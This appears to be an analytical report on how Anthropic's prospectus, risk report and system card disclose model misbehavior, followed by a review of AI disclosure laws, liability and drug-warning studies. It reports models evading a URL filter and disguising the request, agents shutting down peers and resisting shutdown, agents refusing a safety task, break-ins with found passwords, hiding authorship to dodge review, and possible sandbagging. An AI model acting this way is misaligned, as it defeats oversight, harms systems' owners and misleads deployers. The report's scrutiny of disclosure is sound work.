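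Anthropic's risk factors fill about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page filing, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at 69,800 words, or almost five hours of reading. Meta's offering had 15,600 words of risk factors, and that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had 50,400. Meta went public in 2012, and risk factors have generally grown longer since then, which probably explains part of the gap. Few people worry that quantum computers will cause human extinction, so the length of Quantinuum's section suggests that a company can have long risk factors without a risk of that kind.

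Anthropic also had many ordinary risks to cover. It is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, and it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, some of which it must pay for even if customers don't need it.

### Three accounts of misbehavior

The closest documents to compare are the August 2026 risk report, which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and the June system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's later system cards cover models released after the risk report. The warnings journalists have quoted from the prospectus are mostly about Anthropic's models in general.

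The table separates what Anthropic says could happen, what it says has happened and what it measured. "None reported" means neither Nolan nor Mills mentions a figure.

| Subject and document | Possible | Happened | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action: prospectus | Models could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention" | AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail | None reported |
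| Harmful action: risk report | Eight routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning future models' training data | Mythos 5 agents shut down other agents that shared their resources | A rating of "low", which is a judgement and not a rate |
| Harmful action: system card | New routes to harm, because anyone can use Fable 5 | Mythos 5 sometimes acts recklessly or destructively to reach a user's goal | About the same as Opus 4.8 in tests, slightly worse than Mythos Preview |
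| Concealment: prospectus | Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Models have become better at evading some safety techniques | None reported |
| Concealment: risk report | Models may be better at hiding things than Anthropic believes | Mythos 5 disguised a forbidden web request as harmless | Tests in which models did poorly at hiding their reasoning and actions |
| Concealment: system card | Mythos 5 may underperform on purpose in some tests | Mythos 5 often recognises tests, without always writing that it does | Several tests of evaluation awareness and of evading safeguards |
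| Incidents: prospectus | Misbehavior inside the company could undermine its safety research | Four models broke into real systems | None reported beyond the number of models |
| Incidents: risk report | Refusals by groups of agents could cause worse problems if they spread | A group of agents refused a safety research task | None reported |
| Incidents: system card | New routes to harm, as above | Mythos 5 tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review | Six patterns of failure in 886 internal sessions |

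Anthropic's most concrete disclosure to investors was its description of the break-ins. In one of them, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. An investor can understand that without any knowledge of AI. A customer who read only the June card would not have known about it, because Anthropic didn't find the first three incidents until July.

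On concealment, Anthropic mainly told investors that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques and that their alignment may become harder to measure. Investors can't tell from this how good the models already are at evasion, or how well Anthropic can measure alignment now. The system card covers the subject much better, with about 36 pages on whether readers can trust the alignment results. These include tests of whether Mythos 5 can hide a password or misbehave at a very low rate.

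*Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes three episodes from the risk report. In the first, Anthropic asked several agents to look for training data that could make a model misaligned without human reviewers noticing. One agent wrote in a shared notepad that it felt "discomfort" about evading safety monitoring. Others followed, and the group refused to continue. A human supervisor did not notice for three days, and then only because the work was going slowly.

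In the second, Anthropic accidentally put several Mythos 5 agents that were solving mathematics problems into an environment where they shared files, tools and a usage allowance. Some agents shut down others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves.

The third is the one a deployer should probably worry about. Anthropic asked a Mythos 5 agent to extract data from a public webpage but forbade it to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the agent split the web address into pieces to get past the filter, and described the new request in its reasoning as a harmless connection test. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction. If the furniture shop's agent got around a refund limit in a similar way, a manager who checked only its written reasoning might find nothing wrong.

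Mills reports that Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models in the four break-ins pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. This statement covers only those four incidents, but a hurried investor could easily take it to describe Claude models in general, which the web request shows would be wrong. It is also incomplete as an account of the break-ins, since Anthropic had already blamed them partly on the models' own reasoning and recklessness.

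By the time it filed, Anthropic could also tell investors that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of the UK AISI's security test. The model ran without its cyber safeguards, so that rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers, but it is still more informative than the word "could".

### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

In the August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", mainly because it had become less sure of its argument.

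The argument divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Some may be unknown and affect a model's behavior across many situations, and some may be unknown and appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, Anthropic breaks down the risk in the same way:

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

It then argues that the risk from each kind is small. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic concluded that its claims implied a very low risk, but rated the risk "low" because of "increased uncertainty". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents.

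More uncertainty can mean more risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if the argument is right and 5% if it is wrong. If Anthropic is 99% sure of the argument, the total chance is about 0.15%. If it is only 95% sure, the total is about 0.35%, more than double, even though nobody has found a flaw in the argument.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine Anthropic's oversight. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about the risk report, explains that many of the later claims rely on this one. If models can't misbehave in secret, Anthropic's not having seen a kind of misbehavior is good evidence that it is rare.

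Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehavior as reliably as it assumes, since it noticed the break-ins in its security tests only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look. This objection is strong because the models in those tests weren't hiding what they did. The failure was in Anthropic's checking, and a model could escape notice that way without strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities first among the limitations of its argument.

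Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that models are getting better at concealment, while its risk report says they are unlikely to be very good at it. These claims can both be true, because the first is about how the ability is changing and the second is about how strong it is now. Someone who read only the prospectus might worry more than Anthropic's own analysis justifies, and someone who read only the word "low" in the risk report might be too relaxed about next year's models.

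Neither Nolan nor Mills mentions the new rating, and the warnings they quote are consistent with a rating of either "very low" or "low". The warning that measurement may get harder is the closest to reflecting the change, because growing uncertainty is the reason for it. But an investor couldn't tell from that warning that Anthropic had raised a rating, or when.

The summary of the June system card originally rated alignment risk as "low". Anthropic took 16 days to correct this to "very low", the rating in the body of the card. A customer who compared the uncorrected summary with the August risk report would have thought that the risk rating had not changed.

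The rating also excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Anthropic counts a model's processing as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's constitution for Claude, and if it could affect what the model does. If the shop's agent paid $400 because it misread an order, the shop would lose money, but Anthropic wouldn't call the error misalignment.

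### Three passages with a specificity of zero

The specificity formula from the research on SEC filings (names, dates, percentages and sums of money per word) is easy to apply by hand to a short passage from each document. The prospectus passage is the 47 words Nolan quotes from a sentence about misbehavior inside Anthropic. The risk report passage is the sentence explaining the "low" rating, and the system card passage is the first three sentences of its alignment summary. The last row is a passage about Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 loss that *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes from the amended prospectus.

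| Passage | Words | Specific items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus, on misbehavior inside the company | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk report, on the "low" rating | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| System card, on behavior in tests | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Amended prospectus, on the quarterly loss | 32 | 2 ($5.0 billion and $2.0 billion) | 0.06 |

All three passages about misbehavior score zero, but they aren't equally vague. Anthropic compares Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in the system card, and acknowledges that the model sometimes takes destructive actions while aware that they are wrong. A customer choosing between those models could use this. The formula gives no credit for it because models aren't people, places or organisations. If product names counted, the passage would have four specific items and a ratio of about 0.06, the same as the one about the loss. (Software that looks for people's names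 might also count "Claude".)

The formula also ignores plain counts, so "four models" would add nothing to the score. It doesn't distinguish between a statement that something happened and a warning that it might, which is arguably the most important difference between the three documents.

If whole documents were scored, a prospectus could easily beat a system card on specificity because it is full of sums of money and dates, even if it gave no rates of misbehavior. Choosing different passages would also change these results. For example, the June card's 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries would have scored above zero. Three short passages can show what the formula misses, but not which document is more specific overall.

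### The safe harbor doesn't cover a first offering

Anthropic can't use the safe harbor for forecasts in its prospectus, because the 1995 law that created it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering.

Anthropic faces stricter rules instead. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an important false statement or a misleading omission when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company knew about the error or omission. The law limits damages to the offering price of the shares, but that limit is high. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from November 17, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or $58–64 billion in total.

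Warnings still help, because judges had developed a similar defense before Congress created the safe harbor. In a 1993 case about bonds for the Trump Taj Mahal casino, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim over an optimistic forecast because the prospectus had warned in detail about the casino's prospects. The court added that a general warning about risk would not usually be enough.

These rules give a company good reasons to list many risks and to describe known incidents as facts. If Anthropic had warned only that its models "could" break into other companies' systems, after four of them had done so, shareholders would have had an obvious complaint. The rules probably do less to encourage companies to publish how often a model misbehaves, because a figure such as 3% of cases could turn out to be wrong if the test was badly designed, whereas a report that four models broke into real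 systems will stay true. The prospectus is consistent with these incentives, though Anthropic's lawyers may have had other reasons for writing it this way.

### From "may imminently" to "has"

Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stands when it takes effect, so a company has a strong reason to keep correcting it until then. On November 2, a week after the first version, Anthropic added a warning to its risk factors. Rijo quotes the company as telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

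On November 10, five days after METR published its criticism of the August risk report, Anthropic told investors in another amendment to the prospectus that it had now met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

The warning about the near future became a statement about the present in eight days. On this subject, the prospectus gave investors more recent information than the August risk report gave customers, partly because of when each was published. A deployer could reasonably check a vendor's latest share filings between system cards, although little in this update affects the furniture shop's refunds.

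### Unusually candid, or played down?

In the filing, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. Mills calls the filing "unusually candid", and Nolan thinks its risk disclosures are perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to go public.

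Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, that Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, which he attributes to its wanting to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

The journalists and Mowshowitz disagree largely because they compare the prospectus with different things. The journalists compare it with other companies' filings, which don't usually mention human extinction. Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own people believe. By that standard, the prospectus's phrase "could pose" is very mild. Nolan notes that chief executive Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%.

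Mowshowitz's comparison seems more useful for a deployer, because the question is how much of what the vendor knows gets into the document. He was much happier with the August risk report, and praised Anthropic for revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose, such as a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. He therefore found the company franker in a voluntary document than in one where the law punishes omissions. This is one person's judgement, and he has strong views about AI risk, but it fits the comparison of the three documents.

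Anthropic may not deserve too much credit for its most dramatic warnings, because a warning that AI might be powerful enough to threaten humanity can make a company that promises to handle it carefully look more valuable. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) notes that the company presents the share offering itself as a step toward mitigating AI's risks. Telling investors that a model broke into someone's systems with a discovered password has no such advantage, so it is better evidence of candor.

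One company can't represent the industry, and Anthropic publishes more about misbehavior than most vendors. OpenAI is the obvious second case. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* looked ahead to both companies' offering documents and drafted a joke risk factor in which the company couldn't guarantee that its products would not cause "the collapse of civilization". That sentence would fit either company. When OpenAI's prospectus is available, a better test will be whether it presents the July incident at Hugging Face as something that happened, and whether it indicates how often OpenAI's models try to escape a test environment.

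## What do AI disclosure laws require, and what wording do they reward?

Securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason to keep its prospectus accurate. Laws about AI documents are newer and mostly weaker. The main ones are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, which is supplemented by a voluntary code of practice. An American rule on health software covers far fewer products but specifies more exactly what vendors must tell their customers.

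None of them makes a vendor publish how often a general-purpose model deceives people, flatters them or exceeds its permissions.

| Rule | Who must tell whom what | Public? | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Vendors of high-risk systems give deployers instructions for use | For many systems, through an EU database | Usually the vendor, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
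| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Vendors of general-purpose models give documentation to firms that build on them | No | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories send the AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models | At most a summary | The AI Office | None of its own, but the AI Act's fines still apply | In use, voluntary |
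| SB 53 | Large vendors publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and send the state incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Framework and model report only | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Almost the same as SB 53 | Framework and model report only | A new state office receives the reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
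| US health-software rule | Makers of certified health-record software give its users set facts about predictive tools | Mostly no | Certification bodies | Loss of certification | Applied from January 2025; the government proposed dropping it in December 2025 |

### In Europe, the regulator gets the fullest report

Article 13 requires instructions for use, which resemble a drug's package insert. The vendor must describe the system's intended purpose, its measured accuracy, the human oversight it needs and any known circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Experience with drug labels suggests that vendors will have trouble being both concise and complete, and will probably favor completeness.

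The article covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety component in a machine. The furniture shop's refund agent would almost certainly fall outside it. A company that built a hiring tool on a Claude model would usually have to write the instructions itself, using whatever Anthropic had told it about the model.

No vendor has to comply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from June 16, announced that members had approved changes to the law, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the governments' final approval at the end of the month. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service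 updated in October 2026, lists unfinished technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. A deployer might instead object to waiting at least another year for documents it could have had this August.

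Article 53 already applies and is more relevant to the shop. It requires vendors of general-purpose models to give firms that build on a model enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of that model. A European shop that built its own refund agent would probably count as such a firm.

Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, license and training data, but not test results or known failures. Annex XI, the corresponding list for regulators, requires evaluation results. Annex XII therefore entitles the shop to know how much text the model can take in at once, but not how often the model reports a refund it never paid. The shop could argue that nobody can have "a good understanding" of a model's limitations without test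 results. The vendor could answer that it supplied everything on the list and that the Act lets it protect trade secrets.

Under the July 2025 code of practice, signatories must disclose much more about misbehavior, but to the AI Office rather than to deployers. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models. Before or at release, a signatory sends the office a report on how the model behaves, which severe risks the vendor assessed, what the tests found and why the vendor considers the remaining risk acceptable. Vendors must always assess the risk of loss of control, and the code lists misalignment with human intent among the tendencies to consider.

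The public may get a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and the vendor can leave out commercially sensitive material. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

There is a good case for confidential reports, because a vendor may tell a regulator things it would redact for everyone else, as Anthropic did with METR. But deployers benefit only if the AI Office uses what it learns to make vendors change their models or public documents, and outsiders can't yet tell whether it has. The code also gives vendors less legal protection than a formal standard would. According to the Parliament's timeline, only harmonised standards create a presumption that a vendor complies, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

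### California and New York ask about catastrophes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For each new model, the vendor must publish a transparency report that gives the vendor's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Vendors with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes all this meets the reporting requirement.

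The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If the shop's agent refunded $400 when its limit was $100, the loss would be far below that threshold. A vendor could therefore comply with the law without mentioning refunds, flattery or false claims to have finished a task.

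Large vendors must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. They don't have to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, but they send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months.

Vendors must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Most of the definition involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The definition doesn't include deceiving a deployer or its customers. On the facts Anthropic has published, neither the four break-ins nor the false murder tip seems to qualify. The incident in which a Mythos 5 agent disguised a forbidden web request comes closer, but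 Anthropic could argue that it didn't show a greater risk of catastrophe.

The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the state will publish anonymised totals each year, so a deployer may learn that vendors reported six incidents but not whether any involved the model it uses.

If a vendor redacts a published document, the law requires it to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. This gives readers a better chance of distinguishing a withheld result from a test the vendor never ran.

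SB 53 was stricter in earlier drafts. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements, and narrowed the ban on false statements to exempt those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Even before those changes, the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for vendors' safety plans, according to another Assembly analysis.

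New York copied most of California's requirements. The differences in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, include a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations. The framework requirements also differ slightly, although Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's as using California's language. California requires a vendor to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The words "in detail" could give the attorney general grounds to object to a vague framework, but that won't be clear until a case tests them.

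New York also requires a "disclosure statement", which gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people but no information about its models.

### Who will check?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for AI regulation, but its description of SB 53's text seems fair. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) reports that California has adopted standards for independent audits and assessments of AI. It's unclear how far these standards will apply to the documents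 that SB 53 requires.

New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Vendors have been able to register with the state since November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and the attorney general announced an enforcement team a week later (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The state is also setting up a research center to examine whether AI systems are safe and whether people can manipulate them (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026).

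The New York office can write further rules, including new publication requirements, if they would serve safety and transparency. This may be the most valuable part of the law for deployers, because the office might be able to require vendors to publish measured rates of misbehavior without new legislation. A vendor would probably argue that a law about catastrophes doesn't let the office require such rates for misbehavior involving refunds.

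*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing California's SB 53, treats the frameworks' level of detail as something the state still has to decide. It presents the law partly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. By that standard, a framework that discloses very little fails even if it complies with the law.

Courts could also strike down the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to look for state AI laws to challenge, including on First Amendment free speech grounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026).

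### A rule that named the facts

The US health department's HTI-1 rule of December 2023 is more prescriptive. Hospitals use predictive tools inside their health-record software, for example to estimate which patients are developing sepsis. The rule requires a vendor that supplies such a tool with certified software to let users see 31 facts about it, in nine categories. They include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the data behind it, how the vendor tested it for fairness, how well it performs and whether anyone validated it on outside data. For some of these, including outside validation, the vendor can answer that the information isn't available, so the hospital at least knows not to assume that somebody has checked.

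In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) studied the summaries that Epic, a large maker of health-record software, had written for 12 of its models. They combined 15 reporting guidelines into 220 items, and four reviewers checked which items each summary covered. The median summary covered 39%, which is a reason for a disclosure law to name the facts that vendors must report.

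This low figure is a little unfair to Epic, because 77 of the 220 items appeared in only one guideline. All 12 summaries covered several basics, such as what the model predicts and its intended clinical use. But items about reliability, such as outside validation and the uncertainty of the results, appeared in half of the summaries or fewer. The summaries also often omitted results for different groups of patients.

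Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's documentation. At the alert threshold they studied, it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

Both studies came before the rule, so they support the case for it but can't show whether it worked. No one seems to have published a comparison of the same vendor's summaries from before and after January 2025. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement as part of a deregulation package. Removing it before anyone makes that comparison would end the closest thing to an experiment on whether specifying which facts vendors must disclose produces better documents.

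### A promise precise enough to break

Almost all claims about how AI disclosure laws affect vendors' wording are still predictions. In other fields, researchers have observed that vague warnings in company filings do better in court, and the length of drug labels fits the same incentives, though less clearly. For AI, there have been individual disputes and settlements, but apparently no study has compared documents before and after a law took effect.

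SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let the attorney general fine a large vendor for breaking its own framework, but neither sets a minimum standard for what the framework must promise. This rewards vague wording, because a promise to "conduct appropriate evaluations" is hard to break, while a vendor that promises to publish its model's rate of unauthorized transactions before every release can break that promise by publishing a week late.

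The fines are too small to give vendors much reason to be vague. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor has a 5% chance each year of breaking the precise promise and a 0.1% chance of breaking the vague one. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the precise promise adds at most $49,000 a year in expected fines, about 0.01% of revenue for the smallest company the fines apply to. Bad publicity would probably worry the vendor more. Still, the law gives the vendor nothing in return for being precise, so even a small cost is a reason to be vague.

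Ambiguous wording can help a vendor after the fact, as a dispute over SB 53 shows. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group called the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating the law with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards that were missing. OpenAI denied breaking the framework. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods. OpenAI may well have meant this, and the dispute doesn't show that anyone wrote the passage vaguely on purpose.

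The laws may still increase how much vendors publish. xAI released its first extensively documented Grok model in August 2026, SB 53's eighth month in force. This is weak evidence of the law's effect, because xAI had also faced two years of criticism for publishing so little and had signed the safety chapter of the EU code.

### Do lawsuits favor long lists?

Product liability could affect wording more than the disclosure laws do, because damages can be much higher than $1 million. Families have sued chatbot makers for failure to warn, among other claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and was willing to treat the app as a product, at least for claims about its design. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so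 the case never established what an adequate warning would say.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old brought similar claims in California in August 2025. In its response, OpenAI relied partly on its terms of use, which tell users not to treat the model's output as their only source of truth. That warning could apply to any chatbot. OpenAI's lawyers evidently think such wording is useful, but a court may not accept it.

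If courts do accept general cautions, vendors will probably add more of them, for the same reason that drug companies list doubtful side effects. But the suits could also lead vendors to write more specific warnings. A specific warning would be the better defense if plaintiffs can show that a vendor had measured a danger and published only a general caution, much as Wyeth's label mentioned gangrene without clearly explaining how it happens.

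Product liability law mainly pushes vendors to warn about physical and psychological harm to users. American courts generally don't let a business use it to recover purely financial losses, and the vendor's contract probably limits what a deployer can claim. A vendor therefore has a much stronger legal reason to warn about self-harm than about mistakes with refunds.

The new EU Product Liability Directive has the same limitation. It lets people, but not businesses, claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. It covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. If the agent told a customer that a bookcase didn't need fixing to the wall and the bookcase then fell on her, she might have a case against the vendor,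 and perhaps against the shop too, but the shop couldn't use the directive to recover the refunds it overpaid.

The directive requires courts to consider a product's instructions and labelling when they decide whether it is defective. Under the directive's introductory text, however, a manufacturer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", and a warning can't make an unsafe product safe. This should considerably reduce the value of boilerplate, but the introductory text guides interpretation and isn't binding, and a vendor may still think that a long list can't hurt.

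Another provision may have more effect on how specific vendors' disclosures are. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A vendor that published only a caution but had a bad test result on file could then have to produce the result. Nobody has observed these effects yet, because the directive doesn't apply until next week.

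### The risk of publishing a number

The penalties for false statements, however, give vendors a reason to be vague. A specific claim such as "our model falsely reports a refund in 0.3% of conversations" could be wrong, but "our model may make mistakes" is almost impossible to disprove.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act create little legal risk for a vendor that publishes the figures a deployer wants, such as how often a model flatters users. Both laws ban false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the vendor manages it, and whether the vendor follows its framework. An inaccurate flattery rate wouldn't normally violate these bans, and both laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith.

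The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader powers, because it can act against almost any kind of deceptive business practice. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC hasn't publicly accused either company of a particular false statement, so the inquiry isn't evidence that publishing specific figures gets vendors into trouble.

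Smaller cases are better evidence of what wording the law rewards. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency cited a test in which the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. The case would have been harder to bring if Workado had just called its tool "highly accurate".

A 2024 case in Texas involved a claim closer to those in a system card. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a program that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without paying a fine. The settlement requires more detail rather than vaguer claims. If Pieces advertises such a figure, it has to explain what the figure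 means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor support it. It also has to tell customers about known harmful uses.

A vendor can protect itself in the same way by reporting test results instead of promising a failure rate. The statement "The model falsely reported a refund in 12 of 4,000 simulated conversations" stays true even if the rate in the shop turns out to be 2%, while a promise that the shop's rate will be 0.3% could easily be wrong. The test result is also more useful to the shop, which can judge how closely the simulated conversations resemble those with its own customers.

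The FTC inquiry might still discourage vendors from looking for failures, since investigators can request the record of any incident. The little evidence so far suggests otherwise. Anthropic published its sandbox results for Mythos 5.2 in November, about a month after the subpoenas became public. But that is a short time, and outsiders probably wouldn't know if either company had decided not to run an embarrassing test.

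## Do readers act on warnings?

Even if a vendor publishes the figure a deployer needs, the deployer may not read it, or may read it and do nothing. Researchers know much more about how doctors respond to drug warnings than about how deployers respond to vendors' disclosures, because they can use insurance records to compare what doctors prescribed before and after each warning.

Many of these studies use an interrupted time series, which tracks a figure, such as monthly prescriptions, over a long period before and after a warning. Researchers work out the trend before the warning, then check whether the figure jumps or follows a different trend afterwards.

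Simply comparing averages before and after a warning can make it seem that the warning caused a decline that had already begun. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* notes that studies with stronger designs tend to find smaller or mixed effects.

### New patients and existing ones

A boxed warning at least stands out from the dozens of side effects on a typical US label. In March 2020, the FDA announced one for the asthma drug montelukast after reports of depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts. Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, studied the insurance records of roughly 600,000 to 750,000 asthma patients a month from October 2017 to December 2022.

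Before the warning, about 5.8 of every 1,000 patients who weren't taking montelukast started it each month. That rate immediately fell by 1.7, or nearly 30%, and stayed down. Existing use fell much less, by about 5%, from about 160 in 1,000 patients with a supply of the drug at the start of the study to 152 at the end. If the slight upward trend from before the warning had continued, use would have ended up more than 10% higher than it did, but that trend may have been chance.

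The warning came out just as the Covid-19 pandemic began to disrupt medical care. But use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain the fall.

Shanmugam and colleagues suggest several reasons why so many patients carried on. Some patients and doctors may not have heard of the warning. Others may have seen no side effects, or had few alternatives. The furniture shop could easily behave the same way. A bad test result might deter it from choosing a model, but the same result might not make it switch if it had already spent months connecting that model to its order database.

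The results for fluoroquinolones, a group of antibiotics, are harder to interpret. The FDA warned in 2013 that they could cause permanent nerve damage, and it strengthened their boxed warning in 2016. It advised doctors to limit use of the drugs for sinusitis, bronchitis and simple urinary infections, because the risks generally outweigh the benefits. *Association of Fluoroquinolone Prescribing Rates With Black Box Warnings* (Sankar, Swanson and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.72 million visits by patients who had these conditions and were covered by Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people.

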